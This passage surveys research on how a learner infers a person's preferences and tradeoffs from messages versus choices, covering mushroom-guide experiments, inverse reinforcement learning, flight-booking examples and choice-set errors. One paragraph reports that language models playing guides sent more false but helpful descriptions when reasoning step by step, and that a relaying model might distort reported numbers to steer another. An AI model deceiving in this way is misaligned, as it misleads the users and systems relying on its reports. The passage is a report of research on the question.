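Sumers and colleagues tested the model on people who played guides in a mushroom forest. They recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists. The guide could see the first patch on a tourist's route. The tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone, for a horizon of one, two or four. The guides weren't told how the tourists did.

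Guides picked their messages from drop-down menus. To keep descriptions from being much more work than instructions, the researchers cut the number of possible descriptions from 30 to 16 by removing the value zero and the two neutral features, red and solid.

The guides sent 2,772 messages: 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for tourists visiting more than one. Over nine in ten guides used both, although some relied on one type of message far more than other guides did.

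The researchers then gave every message to several software listeners and calculated how much each would earn on average across all 84 patches. In a second test, the listeners also learned from the rewards of their own picks. The last column of the table shows their regret, the points they lost over 25 picks by not taking the best mushroom each time.

| Listener | Average reward | Regret after 25 picks |
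|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that knew it. The researchers attribute this to people not following the model exactly, even when the experiment fixed the horizon for them. Some people presumably gave a general lesson to a tourist with only one stop, and a listener that inferred the horizon from the message could adjust to that. With a single message, that listener earned a little over half of the 1.75 points available to a listener with perfect knowledge.

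The listener that inferred the reasons behind a message outperformed the literal listener only on instructions, where it gained 0.42 points. On descriptions, it lost 0.07. An instruction therefore contains information about the reward that a listener misses if it merely obeys, but can recover by considering why the speaker chose that mushroom over the others in the patch. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to a sentence. The result supports the idea that choices are informative, but the 0.42 compares two ways of reading an instruction and doesn't show that instructions taught listeners more than descriptions.

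Following instructions also hurt the literal listener in the second test. In 57% of instructions, the guide named a mushroom that wasn't the best of the nine, usually because the best wasn't in the patch. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after it had evidence from its own picks that spotted green ones were worth more.

### Exaggeration and exact numbers

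The small loss on descriptions came from the model's assumption that the speaker cares only about what the listener earns, not about honesty. Exaggerating can raise those earnings, because a noisy listener who hears "spotted is +2" will pick the spotted mushroom more reliably than one who hears the true value of +1. So when the pragmatic listener hears "+1", it considers "+2" quite likely. But the guides almost always sent true descriptions, and the listener would have done better to believe them.

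The task and the problem of exaggeration both come from earlier simulations in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021). The simulations compared a speaker who wants the listener to have accurate beliefs with one who wants the listener to choose well from the current menu. The second speaker told the truth 36% of the time. Its listener earned more on the current menu than the truthful speaker's listener (1.28 points against 0.54), but slightly less on other menus (0.52 against 0.54). When the speaker had to consider a wider set of menus, it became more truthful.

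Exaggeration is especially misleading about tradeoffs. A listener who hears "green is +2" and "spotted is +2" will weight them equally, although green is worth twice as much. People seem to exaggerate mainly when they have no good true message to send. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues proposed a model of a speaker who values both accurate beliefs and good decisions. When guides in their study could only send a given message or stay silent, they were more willing to send a false message the more it would help.

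In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had seven language models play the guide and choose among all 30 descriptions. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth and were generally helpful. Asking the models to reason step by step made most of them send more false descriptions, and far more of these were helpful. All seven models are now old, but the result matters for any system in which one model passes a user's preferences on to another, because the first model may adjust the numbers it reports to influence what the second does.

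The experiment with human guides also removed the vagueness of ordinary language. Every description contained an exact number on a scale the listener shared, so guides could not say "green ones are great" and leave the listener to guess whether that meant 1 or 2. Guides could look up the true values at any time.

The exact numbers contributed very little, so they don't make the descriptions look much better than real ones would. A literal listener who heard only "green is good", and so knew that green was worth either 1 or 2, would earn 1.25 points per patch, compared with 1.28 after "green is +2". Knowing that green is good is enough because the listener has heard about no other feature to weigh it against.

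Exact values matter when there is a second feature. After "green is good and spotted is good", the listener would be equally likely to take a solid green mushroom worth 2 points or a spotted red one worth 1. With exact values for both features, it would nearly always take the solid green one. But each tourist received only one message, so no guide could state a tradeoff. Descriptions worked better at longer horizons because the tourist learned from them which feature to look for. The experiment doesn't show how well people would convey the ratio between two features by either method.

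### Free language and longer tasks

Later studies have relaxed some of these restrictions, mostly in tasks where the learner needs to know how something works rather than what someone wants. *How²* (2025) studies an agent that asks how to do things. One of its simulated teachers replies with exact commands, such as "move from I12 to A1 with quantity 1". The paper hypothesizes that such answers help most immediately but are the hardest to reuse, because the item may be in a different slot next time. This is the same problem the mushroom guide had, but in a task that takes several steps.

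Guides in the mushroom task sent only one message. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a planner chooses a series of alerts for a person doing a time-critical task, considering how each alert will affect the way the person interprets the next. The planner aims to keep the person's beliefs accurate over a fixed horizon, whereas the mushroom guide aims for reward. The models predict that planning helps most when the listener already knows a lot and can fill in what the alerts leave out.

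A listener that fills in missing details also has to notice when a speaker doesn't intend it to. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave language models building instructions with details missing. One fictional speaker expected the models to work out the details from context, and another meant only what she said. With the first speaker, GPT, Claude and Gemini chose the contextually plausible reading 98%, 92% and 89% of the time. With the second, feedback suggested that this reading was probably wrong, but they still chose it 79%, 92% and 70% of the time. Claude didn't adjust to the speaker at all, and GPT and Gemini adjusted much less than a listener that inferred each speaker's habits from the evidence would have.

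*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest free-language parallel to the guides' task. Its 120 participants played simple video games without knowing the rules, then wrote advice for people who had never played. These were long-horizon messages, because the writers couldn't see what situations the next player would face. The advice was largely descriptive, as the horizon model would predict. Participants explained something about how the game worked in 88% of messages, and how a player could lose in 74%.

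Advice from an earlier player cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. It also helped a software learner, which scored each possible set of rules partly by how likely someone who believed those rules would be to write that message. In four of the games, players and software agents that received warnings died 37% to 67% less often. But wrong or imprecise advice caused problems. In one game, a player and a software agent wrongly warned about harmless green blocks avoided them for the first three rounds, while others touched them five times on average. The software learner also struggled with human advice in a game where objects combined in complicated ways, because people described the combinations imprecisely. A rule about how several things interact, such as a tradeoff between two features, is harder to put into words than "Yellow kills you".

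## What happens as the number of features grows

With two features, such as fare and stops, a learner has only one tradeoff to find. Suppose the assistant records ten features of each flight, including journey time, legroom and departure time. Ten features make 45 pairs, each with its own tradeoff, but the assistant needs to learn only nine of them, the dollar value of each feature other than the fare. It can then calculate the rest by division. For example, if avoiding a stop is worth $140 to the traveller and saving an hour is worth $40, then avoiding a stop is worth as much as saving three and a half hours.

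With d features, there are d − 1 independent tradeoffs to learn, provided the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the traveller minds a stop more at night, however, stops and departure time interact, and the pair needs an extra weight. Ten features could require up to 45 such weights, one for each pair.

### How many choices it takes

Suppose each of the nine dollar values could lie anywhere from $0 to $400. If the traveller never makes a mistake, six well-placed choices narrow one value to a range of $6.25, so 54 choices narrow all nine. Choices between two options can't guarantee the same precision any faster, because each carries at most one bit and the task takes 54. The general formula is

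choices needed ≈ (d − 1) × log₂(range / error)

Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of choices, while halving the error adds only one choice per tradeoff.

This plan relies on pairs of flights that differ only in fare and one other feature, but real flights usually differ in several. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) contains a theorem that covers this harder case. The differences between two flights form a list of d numbers, and the traveller's choice depends on which side of a flat boundary the list falls. The learner aims to predict her choice correctly for all but a small share ε of new pairs.

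A learner that sees her choices on randomly drawn pairs needs about d/ε choices. A learner that looks through random pairs and asks only about those it selects needs about d × log(1/ε) answers. Both results hold for a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the numbers grow, not how many choices a real system would need.

| Features | Wrong predictions allowed | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
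|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20 | 7 |
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 33 |
| 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 66 |
| 50 | 1% | 5,000 | 332 |

Random pairs become wasteful as the learner improves, because once it predicts 99% of choices correctly, only about one random pair in a hundred reveals an error. Balcan and Long's selective learner queries only pairs that are close to a tie under its current estimate. Both columns grow in proportion to the number of features, so the selective learner's advantage comes from the accuracy required.

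Mistaken choices further increase the number of questions needed. Under the noisy choice model with β at 5, estimating the value of avoiding a stop to within about $10 took 16 near-ties. If the other features behaved the same way and each question concerned only one feature, estimating nine values would take 144 near-ties, or 576 to reduce the error to $5.

### Bookings and order forms

A traveller doesn't choose her bookings to be informative. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses a learner that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever its behaviour is worse than hers by more than ε, she shows it what she would have done. If the learner can't choose the tasks, it makes at most about d² × log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of features, and in the worst case at least about d × log(1/ε). These bounds apply to the number of mistakes, not to the time learning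 takes, so an assistant might book flights for years before a route exposes a wrong weight. And if every flight on the traveller's routes includes one free bag, her bookings will never show what a bag is worth to her.

But if the learner can design the tasks, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many features there are, because each demonstration can provide information about every feature at once.

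An order form works similarly. Suppose an airline offers nine optional extras at separate prices, and a traveller ticks the ones she wants. A tick shows that she values the extra at more than its price, and a blank shows that she values it at less. Six forms with well-chosen prices would narrow each of the nine values to a $6.25 range. Filling in one form amounts to choosing among 2⁹ = 512 options, so it can convey nine bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two options.

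This supports the part of the conjecture about larger sets of actions. When each new feature also gives the person something new to accept or refuse, a single demonstration can keep up with the growing number of tradeoffs. The traveller still makes nine decisions per form, though, so she fills out fewer forms without saving effort. Airlines also sell many features only in bundles, so a traveller who books a roomy nonstop flight at a good hour shows that she accepts the bundle but not how much she values each feature.

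A learner needs fewer choices if it only has to rank a fixed list. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies this problem. Ranking 100 flights with no information about their features takes about 525 bits. If the ranking depends on d known features, the number of possible rankings of n options grows only like n²ᵈ, so a learner needs only about d × log n well-chosen comparisons on average. The paper's method skips any pair whose order it can infer from earlier answers. If it chose pairs at random, it would need answers for almost all 4,950 pairs of flights.

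They compare this to an eye test, where an optician finds one prescription among millions by repeatedly asking "better or worse?" An assistant can stop asking once all the tradeoffs that are still possible rank the listed flights in the same order. It then knows how the user ranks those flights, but it may not know exactly how much of one feature the user would trade for another, so it could be unable to rank a new flight.

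### What one sentence removes

If the traveller says "I only care about the fare and the number of stops", the assistant has one tradeoff to learn instead of nine. It needs six well-placed choices instead of 54, and it can ignore the other eight features when it interprets a booking.

Learning the same thing from choices is slow if the assistant expects every feature to matter. It takes six halvings to show that a window seat is worth less than $6.25, as many as it takes to find the value of avoiding a stop. An assistant that expected only one feature besides the fare to matter could learn faster by offering a flight that is better on four features at once for a few dollars more. Her answer would show whether the important feature was among those four, and four such questions would be enough to find it among nine. The sentence therefore saves the most questions when the learner has no reason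 to think that most features are irrelevant.

In robotics, *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer from a person's instruction which features are relevant. It outperformed earlier methods with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

More features also make it harder for a person to act on all of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen. She might steer it carefully around the stove but forget to keep it away from people. A learner that assumes she attended to every feature would infer that she doesn't much mind a knife near people.

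Their robot looks for features that the demonstrations covered poorly. It keeps what it learned about the well-covered ones, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and sets weights close to zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements and tells her which features to focus on. In simulations with four relevant features and four distractors, correcting the estimates improved on a standard question-asking method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the corrected estimates and the explanations each helped and worked best together.

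This weakens one reason for the conjecture. Lin and colleagues observed that flight choices kept providing evidence about all eight features, while customers kept mentioning the same few. But their model assumed that a customer always wanted the flight with the highest score. If people consider only a few features when they choose, their choices, like their words, reflect only a few features.

### Software teachers that show or tell

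Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, compared the two channels while increasing the number of possible colours and shapes. They trained pairs of neural networks, one as teacher and one as student, on a task much like mushroom picking. Objects always differed only in colour and shape, but each colour and each shape had its own value, so adding more of them gave the teacher more values to convey.

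Each object has one of n colours and one of n shapes. Colours are worth between −6 and 6 points, and shapes between −3 and 3. With three of each, the colours are always worth −6, 0 and 6 and the shapes −3, 0 and 3, but which colour or shape has which value changes from game to game. The teacher sees the values and sends a signal, but doesn't know which three objects the student will be offered. The student then picks one of the three.

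In the language version, the teacher sends up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80. The symbols mean nothing at first, so the networks must develop their own code over 128,000 games. In the demonstration version, the teacher picks two menus of three objects and shows which object it would take from each. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the possible assignments of values and tested them on the rest.

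With three colours and three shapes, students who learned from demonstrations did better on the unseen assignments than students who learned from language. The order reversed with four, five and six of each. Scores with language barely changed from four to five and dipped slightly at six, while scores with demonstrations kept falling.

The number of possible assignments grows quickly, because n colours can share out n values in n! ways and so can n shapes.

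| Colours and shapes (of each) | Possible assignments | Bits needed | Possible menus of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 5.2 | 84 |
| 4 | 576 | 9.2 | 560 |
| 5 | 14,400 | 13.8 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 518,400 | 19.0 | 7,140 |

Two choices from random menus of three carry at most 3.2 bits of information. That is too little to identify the assignment even with three colours and three shapes, and the shortfall grows with the number of features. This might seem to explain why demonstrations did worse.

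But the teacher decides which menus to show instead of drawing them at random, so a student can learn from that decision as well as from the choices. With six colours and six shapes, there are about 25 million pairs of menus, 49 times the number of assignments. Networks trained together could in principle use each pair as a code for one assignment.

Yu and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment with four colours and shapes that varied the length of the signal. Five demonstrations allow about 450 billion signals and five symbols only 3.3 billion, yet language did better as the signals got longer. Demonstrations had enough capacity, but the networks didn't learn to use it. The researchers suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of general statements such as "red is good", which would make a good demonstration harder to find.

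The advantage of demonstrations in the smallest task is less convincing. That task has only 36 assignments, so the networks trained on about 29 and were tested on about seven new ones. On the training assignments, language did about as well as demonstrations, which suggests that the language pairs had partly memorised them. With four colours and shapes, the networks trained on about 460 assignments. Language may therefore have overtaken demonstrations partly because the training set was larger, and not only because the task was harder.

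The researchers also made teachers less knowledgeable by training them on fewer assignments. Demonstrations became much less useful when teachers had seen around 20% of the assignments. At 5%, students who saw demonstrations guessed at random, while those who received messages still did well above chance. In the run the researchers examined, the least knowledgeable language teacher used only two different messages.

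A choice between two messages can carry at most one bit, so a student in this task can do fairly well with only a rough idea of what is good. Messages from a better-trained teacher were also rough. One was associated with high average values for red, blue, squares and circles, and another with high average values for green, squares and pentagons. The researchers conclude that messages conveyed which colours and shapes were worth more, but not the exact amounts.

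### People who show or tell

Language also did better on harder material in experiments with people, but these experiments made the material harder in a different way. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had 208 pairs of participants play a collecting game like the earlier robot game, but with objects worth +1 or −1. Between rounds, some teachers typed messages, and others replayed the round while the learner watched.

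The objects differed in colour, shape and fill, which made eight kinds. In the simplest version, one feature determined which objects were good, for example all the blue ones. The harder versions used combinations of features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". After the last round, learners said whether each kind was good or bad.

Learners who received messages identified more kinds correctly, and their lead grew as the rule became more complex. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. After seeing a teacher collect mostly triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

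No set of weights on colour and fill could represent the combined rule. The good kinds are filled pink and hollow blue, and the bad kinds are filled blue and hollow pink. Each pair includes both colours and both fills once, so a weighted sum would give both pairs the same total. The experiment therefore tested how well people convey interactions between features. It involved no exchange rates and always used three features.

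A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why language had done better. Some teachers could see only where each object was and whether it was good, not its colour, shape or fill. Those who used language resorted to messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", which did not help in the next round. Their learners did much worse, while learners who watched demonstrations were barely affected.

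Language had worked because teachers could name features that the learners also saw. The teachers who demonstrated did little to make their demonstrations informative, and in 75% of rounds they just collected as many points as possible. They found this easy, but their learners had trouble working out the rule.

An earlier study of 164 pairs, *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), shows more about conveying how much objects are worth, because its objects had values between −10 and 10 points. Circles were good, triangles worthless and squares bad, and colour determined how good a circle was or how bad a square was. The table gives learners' average scores, out of a possible 186.

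| Teaching method | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages didn't improve the average score when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. A traveller could have the same problem if she asks for "a decent airport" and nothing in the assistant's data matches her idea of decent.

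When teacher and learner could both see the colours and shapes, demonstrations and messages led to almost equal scores. But demonstrations taught learners which objects were good without teaching them how the objects' values compared. The researchers estimated learners' feature weights from their last three rounds of play. Learners who had watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general. Only those who had received messages from a teacher who saw the colours gave enough extra weight to the most valuable colour of circle.

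Words conveyed relative amounts better than actions did, which seems to contradict the conjecture, but the demonstrations contained few tradeoffs. A good player collects every circle in a cluster, whether it is worth 8 points or 2, and the learner sees only the total. Teachers had to give something up only when they chose one cluster over another. The messages weren't very precise either, since even the researchers' favourite teacher just mentioned yellow circles four times and then added "any other circles too". This conveys that yellow circles are worth more than the others, but not how many times more.

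### Which kind of growth favours which channel

These studies made tasks larger or harder in several ways, but none increased the number of unknown exchange rates. In Yu and colleagues' smallest task, moving up one colour was always worth 6 points and moving up one shape was always worth 3. A student could learn this ratio once during training and use it in every game, so the teacher only had to convey the order of the colours and the order of the shapes. The traveller's assistant doesn't have this advantage, because another customer might value avoiding a stop at $30 or $300.

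| What grows | What the learner has to find out | Better channel |
|---|---|---|
| Features the person doesn't care about | Which features to ignore | Language |
| Colours and shapes that share out fixed values | Their order | Language, with four or more of each |
| Features that combine in a rule | The combination | Language, if both sides can name the features |
| Features that the speaker can't see or name | Which options are good | Actions |
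| Extras that the person can accept or refuse separately | The value of each | Actions, in theory |
| Features that matter by unknown amounts | A new exchange rate for each | Not tested |

The conjecture is about the case in the last row. Both channels have more to convey as the number of features grows. The flight game's eight weights took at least 12 choices to identify, and 40 such weights would take at least 59. A customer who described two new features in each message would need four messages to cover eight features and 20 to cover 40. On these figures, going from eight features to 40 slows both channels by a factor of about five.

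For the conjecture to hold, words must get worse at conveying tradeoffs faster than choices do as the number of features grows. This could happen if people mention the same few features however many there are, and rarely give amounts. Leaving features out might not matter much, though, if those features have small weights. Choices might also get worse just as quickly if people consider only a few features when choosing.

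Longer menus also change how useful each channel is, so an experiment that added features and options together couldn't show which one caused a change.

### A direct test

A direct test would give each participant a new set of exchange rates and vary the number of features that matter between four, eight, 16 and 32. The weights should take any value within a range, not just one of five fixed values as in the flight game. Participants should learn their weights by earning points from options, because someone who can read "$140" on a screen can copy it.

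One group would then choose from menus and another would type messages for the same amount of time. A third group would answer questions such as "How much more would you pay to avoid a stop?" Comparing the second and third groups would show whether people don't know their tradeoffs or know them but don't volunteer them. Random assignment would make the groups equally good, on average, at learning their own weights.

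The researchers would compare the learner's estimate of each exchange rate with the true one. They would also test the learner on new menus whose best two options are almost tied, since a learner with the wrong exchange rates can still do well when one option is clearly best. In separate conditions, they would lengthen the menus or add irrelevant features while keeping the number of relevant features constant.

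If the conjecture is right, choices will produce smaller errors than free messages, and the gap will widen as the number of relevant features grows from four to 32. If the gap stays the same, actions convey tradeoffs more precisely, but their advantage doesn't grow with the number of features. If the gap closes when people answer direct questions, designers could get much of the benefit of actions by asking for the numbers.

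## What the learner must assume about the person who chooses

When the traveller took the $320 one-stop flight from a menu of four, the assistant concluded that avoiding a stop was worth between $100 and $180 to her. The upper limit came from the $500 nonstop flight, which it assumed she had seen and rejected. Suppose a search filter had hidden every flight above $400. A traveller who values avoiding a stop at $250 would have booked the nonstop if she had seen it. Instead, she takes the same $320 one-stop flight from the three that remain, and the assistant again concludes that she values avoiding a stop at less than $180. Her choice shows only that avoiding a stop is worth more than $100 to her.

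The assistant can estimate a tradeoff from a choice only by making assumptions about the person who chose. It has to assume which flights she considered, which features mattered to her, how often she errs, whether she would weigh the features the same way another time, and whether she was choosing for herself or to teach the assistant something. A wrong assumption often shifts the inferred range without widening it, so the assistant can end up with a narrow range that excludes the true value.

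### Options the person never considered

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a learner is wrong about the options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

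They tested such errors in four simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from one randomly generated set, and the robot interpreted that path as a choice from a different set. The robot then planned its own route, and its regret was how much less reward it earned than a robot that knew the true set. Regret could be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes moved the robot's estimate closer to the true reward.

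| The set the robot assumed | Did the person have the best path? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Did both | No | 2.059 |

The median was zero in every row because most errors were too small to change the robot's route. A few very large losses, the worst of them 24.7, produced the high average in the last row. With 24 cases per row, the exact size of that average means little, but there is a clear reason why this kind of error is the worst.

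Suppose the traveller's employer makes her use a booking site that offers only a two-stop flight at $600 and a three-stop flight at $700, and she takes the first. The assistant wrongly assumes that she chose from a public website that lists her flight alongside a $400 one-stop and a $450 nonstop. Her flight is the worst on that list in both price and stops, so under the noisy choice model her choice makes weights that reward higher prices and more stops more probable. If the assistant had also included the $700 flight in its list, the fact that she turned it down would have been evidence against those weights.

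The hidden nonstop is the milder error in the fourth row. The assistant's list contains every flight the traveller saw, plus one she would have preferred. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who overlooks options for a realistic reason. This person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although the best path avoided both the goal and the lava. The robot's regret was 0.666 because it wrongly inferred that the person had rejected one path.

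When the best path was available to the person, adding options to the assumed set and omitting them from it had equal and opposite effects. The person makes the same choice from the true set as from the assumed one, so swapping the two sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. If the original and swapped cases are equally likely, the errors cancel on average.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume a large set of options when in doubt, since that makes the worst kind of error less likely. But this advice would not help the traveller whose filter hid the nonstop flight, because the assistant's list of options was already too large.

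Language can easily correct some of these errors. The traveller might say "I only looked at flights under $400", and the assistant would drop the nonstop from its list. Her filter is also evidence of how much she is willing to pay if she set it herself, but not if it was the website's default. But she can't report a flight she never noticed, so the assistant would have to tell her about it and ask whether she would have taken it. Her answer would be a new choice from a menu that both of them know.

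### Features missing from the list

Suppose the traveller will pay $80 extra to fly with her favourite airline, where she collects miles, but the assistant records only fares and stops. What the assistant learns depends on how the airline is related to fares and stops.

If her favourite airline operates all the nonstop flights on her usual routes and a rival operates the one-stop flights, she will take the nonstop until it costs $220 more. The assistant will conclude that avoiding a stop is worth the whole $220 to her. On a new route where the rival flies nonstop and her favourite airline doesn't, she would pay only $60 extra for the nonstop, but the assistant will pay up to $220.

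If each airline operates the nonstop on half of her routes, her preference will flip at a fare gap of $220 on some routes and $60 on others. If the fare gaps are spread evenly around $140, the assistant's estimate will still be about $140, but it will infer that she chooses carelessly because it can't explain why she chose differently in similar cases. An omitted feature therefore looks like noise if it is unrelated to the other features, but it distorts the estimated tradeoff if it is correlated with one of them.

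If her airline tends to charge more, her loyalty will also make her look less bothered by high fares than she is. The assistant will then underestimate the weight she puts on fare, and because it divides by that weight to get dollar values, it will overestimate the value of every other feature.

More bookings on the same routes wouldn't correct these figures, but it could help if she said, "I stick with one airline for the miles." The assistant would then know which feature it was missing and why her bookings follow this pattern. It could add the airline to its list, or show her pairs of flights from the same airline so that loyalty can't affect her answer.

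This works only if she knows what influences her and the assistant can see the features she names, as the learner can in the collecting game of Sumers and colleagues. If the assistant has no record of which airline operates a flight, it can't estimate a weight on the airline from either her choices or her remarks. It could still learn from her remark that its list of features is incomplete, which is a reason to trust its $220 estimate less.

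### The wrong amount of noise

According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the noisy choice model remains the usual way to represent human feedback, although it doesn't capture everything about how people decide. A learner that uses the model also needs a value for β, the person's reliability.

That value doesn't affect the tradeoff if the learner estimates the overall scale of the weights from the choices, but it does if an engineer fixes both β and the weight on fare in advance. Suppose the traveller's true β is 5 and she values avoiding a stop at $140. When a nonstop costs $100 more than a one-stop flight, she takes it 88% of the time. An assistant that assumes a lower β, meaning she errs more often, infers a bigger difference in value between the flights to account for such a consistent preference. One that assumes she hardly ever errs infers that the flights are nearly tied,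 because otherwise she would take the one-stop flight less than 12% of the time.

The following table shows the value that the assistant would settle on after many choices.

| β the assistant assumes | From gaps of $100 | From gaps of $180 | From both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 | $80 | $140 |
| 5 | $140 | $140 | $140 |
| 10 | $120 | $160 | $140 |
| 50 | $104 | $176 | $140 |

An assistant that sees only gaps of $100 can't discover its mistake, because any β it assumes fits the 88% perfectly with some value for the stop. Choices on both sides of the true value would cancel the error in this example and let the assistant estimate β instead of assuming it.

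*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) simulated a robot that learns a person's reward function by watching her move around a grid, and varied how much noise the robot assumed in her choices. The simulated person knew how the robot learned and chose her path to teach it. The robot did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. When it assumed she moved at random, it learned nothing from her path. When it assumed she chose perfectly, many reward functions predicted the same path, so she could not show it which one was hers.

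A learner can also assume the wrong kind of noise in a person's choices. The formula treats every option as a separate alternative, even if two of them are the same flight. Airlines often sell one flight under two flight numbers. The traveller takes a $420 nonstop over a $300 one-stop flight 73% of the time, but if the one-stop flight is listed twice, the formula predicts only 58%. A real traveller would see that the two listings are the same flight and still take the nonstop 73% of the time. The assistant would then estimate the value of avoiding a stop at $154, when it is really $140. With ten copies of the one-stop flight, the estimate would be $186. Longer menus need more care because they are likely to contain more near-copies.

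Models that allow the random terms of similar options to be correlated can avoid this problem, but choices don't fully determine those terms. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) points out that adding the same random amount to every option's value leaves all choices unchanged, though this particular ambiguity doesn't affect tradeoffs. Removing duplicate listings before inference is simpler, and the traveller could help by saying which flights are all the same to her.

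*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a much more pessimistic claim about comparisons between pairs. It measures how far people's true choice probabilities depart from the best-fitting version of the noisy choice model. With no departure, the number of comparisons needed for n items grows like n log n. The paper claims to prove that with any departure, the number grows like n². For 500 items, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from about 4,500 comparisons to 250,000. At that size, a departure of only about 0.0016 percentage points is enough to matter, and no group of people fits the model that closely.

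The theorem assumes that the pairs are random. According to the paper, well-chosen pairs can restore the lower figure if the size of the departure is known. The theorem also treats each item's score as a separate unknown. An assistant that estimates ten weights has far fewer unknowns than one that scores 500 flights independently, so the theorem doesn't show that it would need 250,000 choices. The theorem is still another reason to choose questions carefully.

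Language gives the assistant only limited help with noise in the traveller's choices. If she says "I clicked the wrong one", the assistant can discard that choice. If she says "I nearly took the other one", it learns that she valued the two flights almost equally, which narrows down the tradeoff more than the choice alone does. But she probably can't say how often she picks the worse of two flights, so the assistant will have to learn that from her behaviour.

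### One person with settled preferences

An assistant that updates one set of weights from every booking also assumes that all the bookings come from the same person. Suppose a couple share an account and each makes half the bookings. One values avoiding a stop at $40 and the other at $240. When the nonstop costs well over $40 extra but well under $240, only the second person takes it, so the assistant will settle on about $140 and serve both badly. If the second person starts making most of the bookings, the estimate will rise, although neither person's preferences have changed.

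Companies do something similar when they train a language model on comparisons made by many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the resulting score depends on whose comparisons the company collected, how it sampled them and how it fitted the model, so it isn't a neutral "human preference". The couple could solve the problem with a short message such as "this one's for Sam".

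One person may also still be finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is learning to act well. A common assumption is that such a person has no regret in the long run, meaning her average loss compared with the best fixed behaviour shrinks towards zero. Even then, her choices don't generally reveal all her preferences. A new flyer who tries one connecting flight, hates it and books nonstops from then on may soon be choosing perfectly, but her bookings won't show whether the second-best option is slightly worse or terrible.

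The paper gets a guarantee by assuming the noisy choice model instead, in which people still occasionally try worse options and try terrible ones least. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how often the person visits each situation. The paper also notes that a person would need to already know the value of every option to follow this model exactly, and someone still learning does not.

A more basic problem is that the same person may weigh two features differently depending on how they are asked. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally attractive. In one question, the first of two road safety programmes would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, and the second would cost $12 million and leave 570. Compared with the second, the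 first costs about $614,000 for each additional casualty it prevents.

Of the people who chose between the programmes, 67% took the safer one. Among those who instead matched the programmes by filling in a missing figure, only 4% gave answers that favoured the safer one. Most people's choices implied that preventing a casualty was worth more than $614,000, while nearly everyone's matches implied that it was worth less. Tversky and colleagues proposed that people give the more prominent feature, here safety, more weight when they choose than when they match.

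*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended this to other ways of asking. People favoured the option that was better on the most important feature more often when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred it than when they matched options or stated a value in money. Rating scales gave results in between. So asking in words doesn't always give a different answer from observing a choice. "How much more do you like the nonstop?" should lead people to emphasise the most important feature as much as choosing from a menu does, but "How much would you pay to avoid the stop?" should lead them to emphasise it less.

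In three experiments, Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked gambles differently when rating how attractive they were than when naming a buying price. A simple change in weights didn't fit the results, so the researchers disputed that explanation and proposed that people judge gambles by a different process under each method. If that is right, an assistant couldn't convert a stated price into the tradeoff behind a person's choices just by increasing the weight on the prominent feature.

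Suppose the traveller tells the assistant that avoiding a stop is worth $140 to her, but she cares most about an easy journey and keeps booking nonstop flights that cost $180 more. Her choices precisely convey a tradeoff that she would not state. An assistant that treats her statement and her choices as noisy evidence of a single number will settle on a value in between that fits neither.

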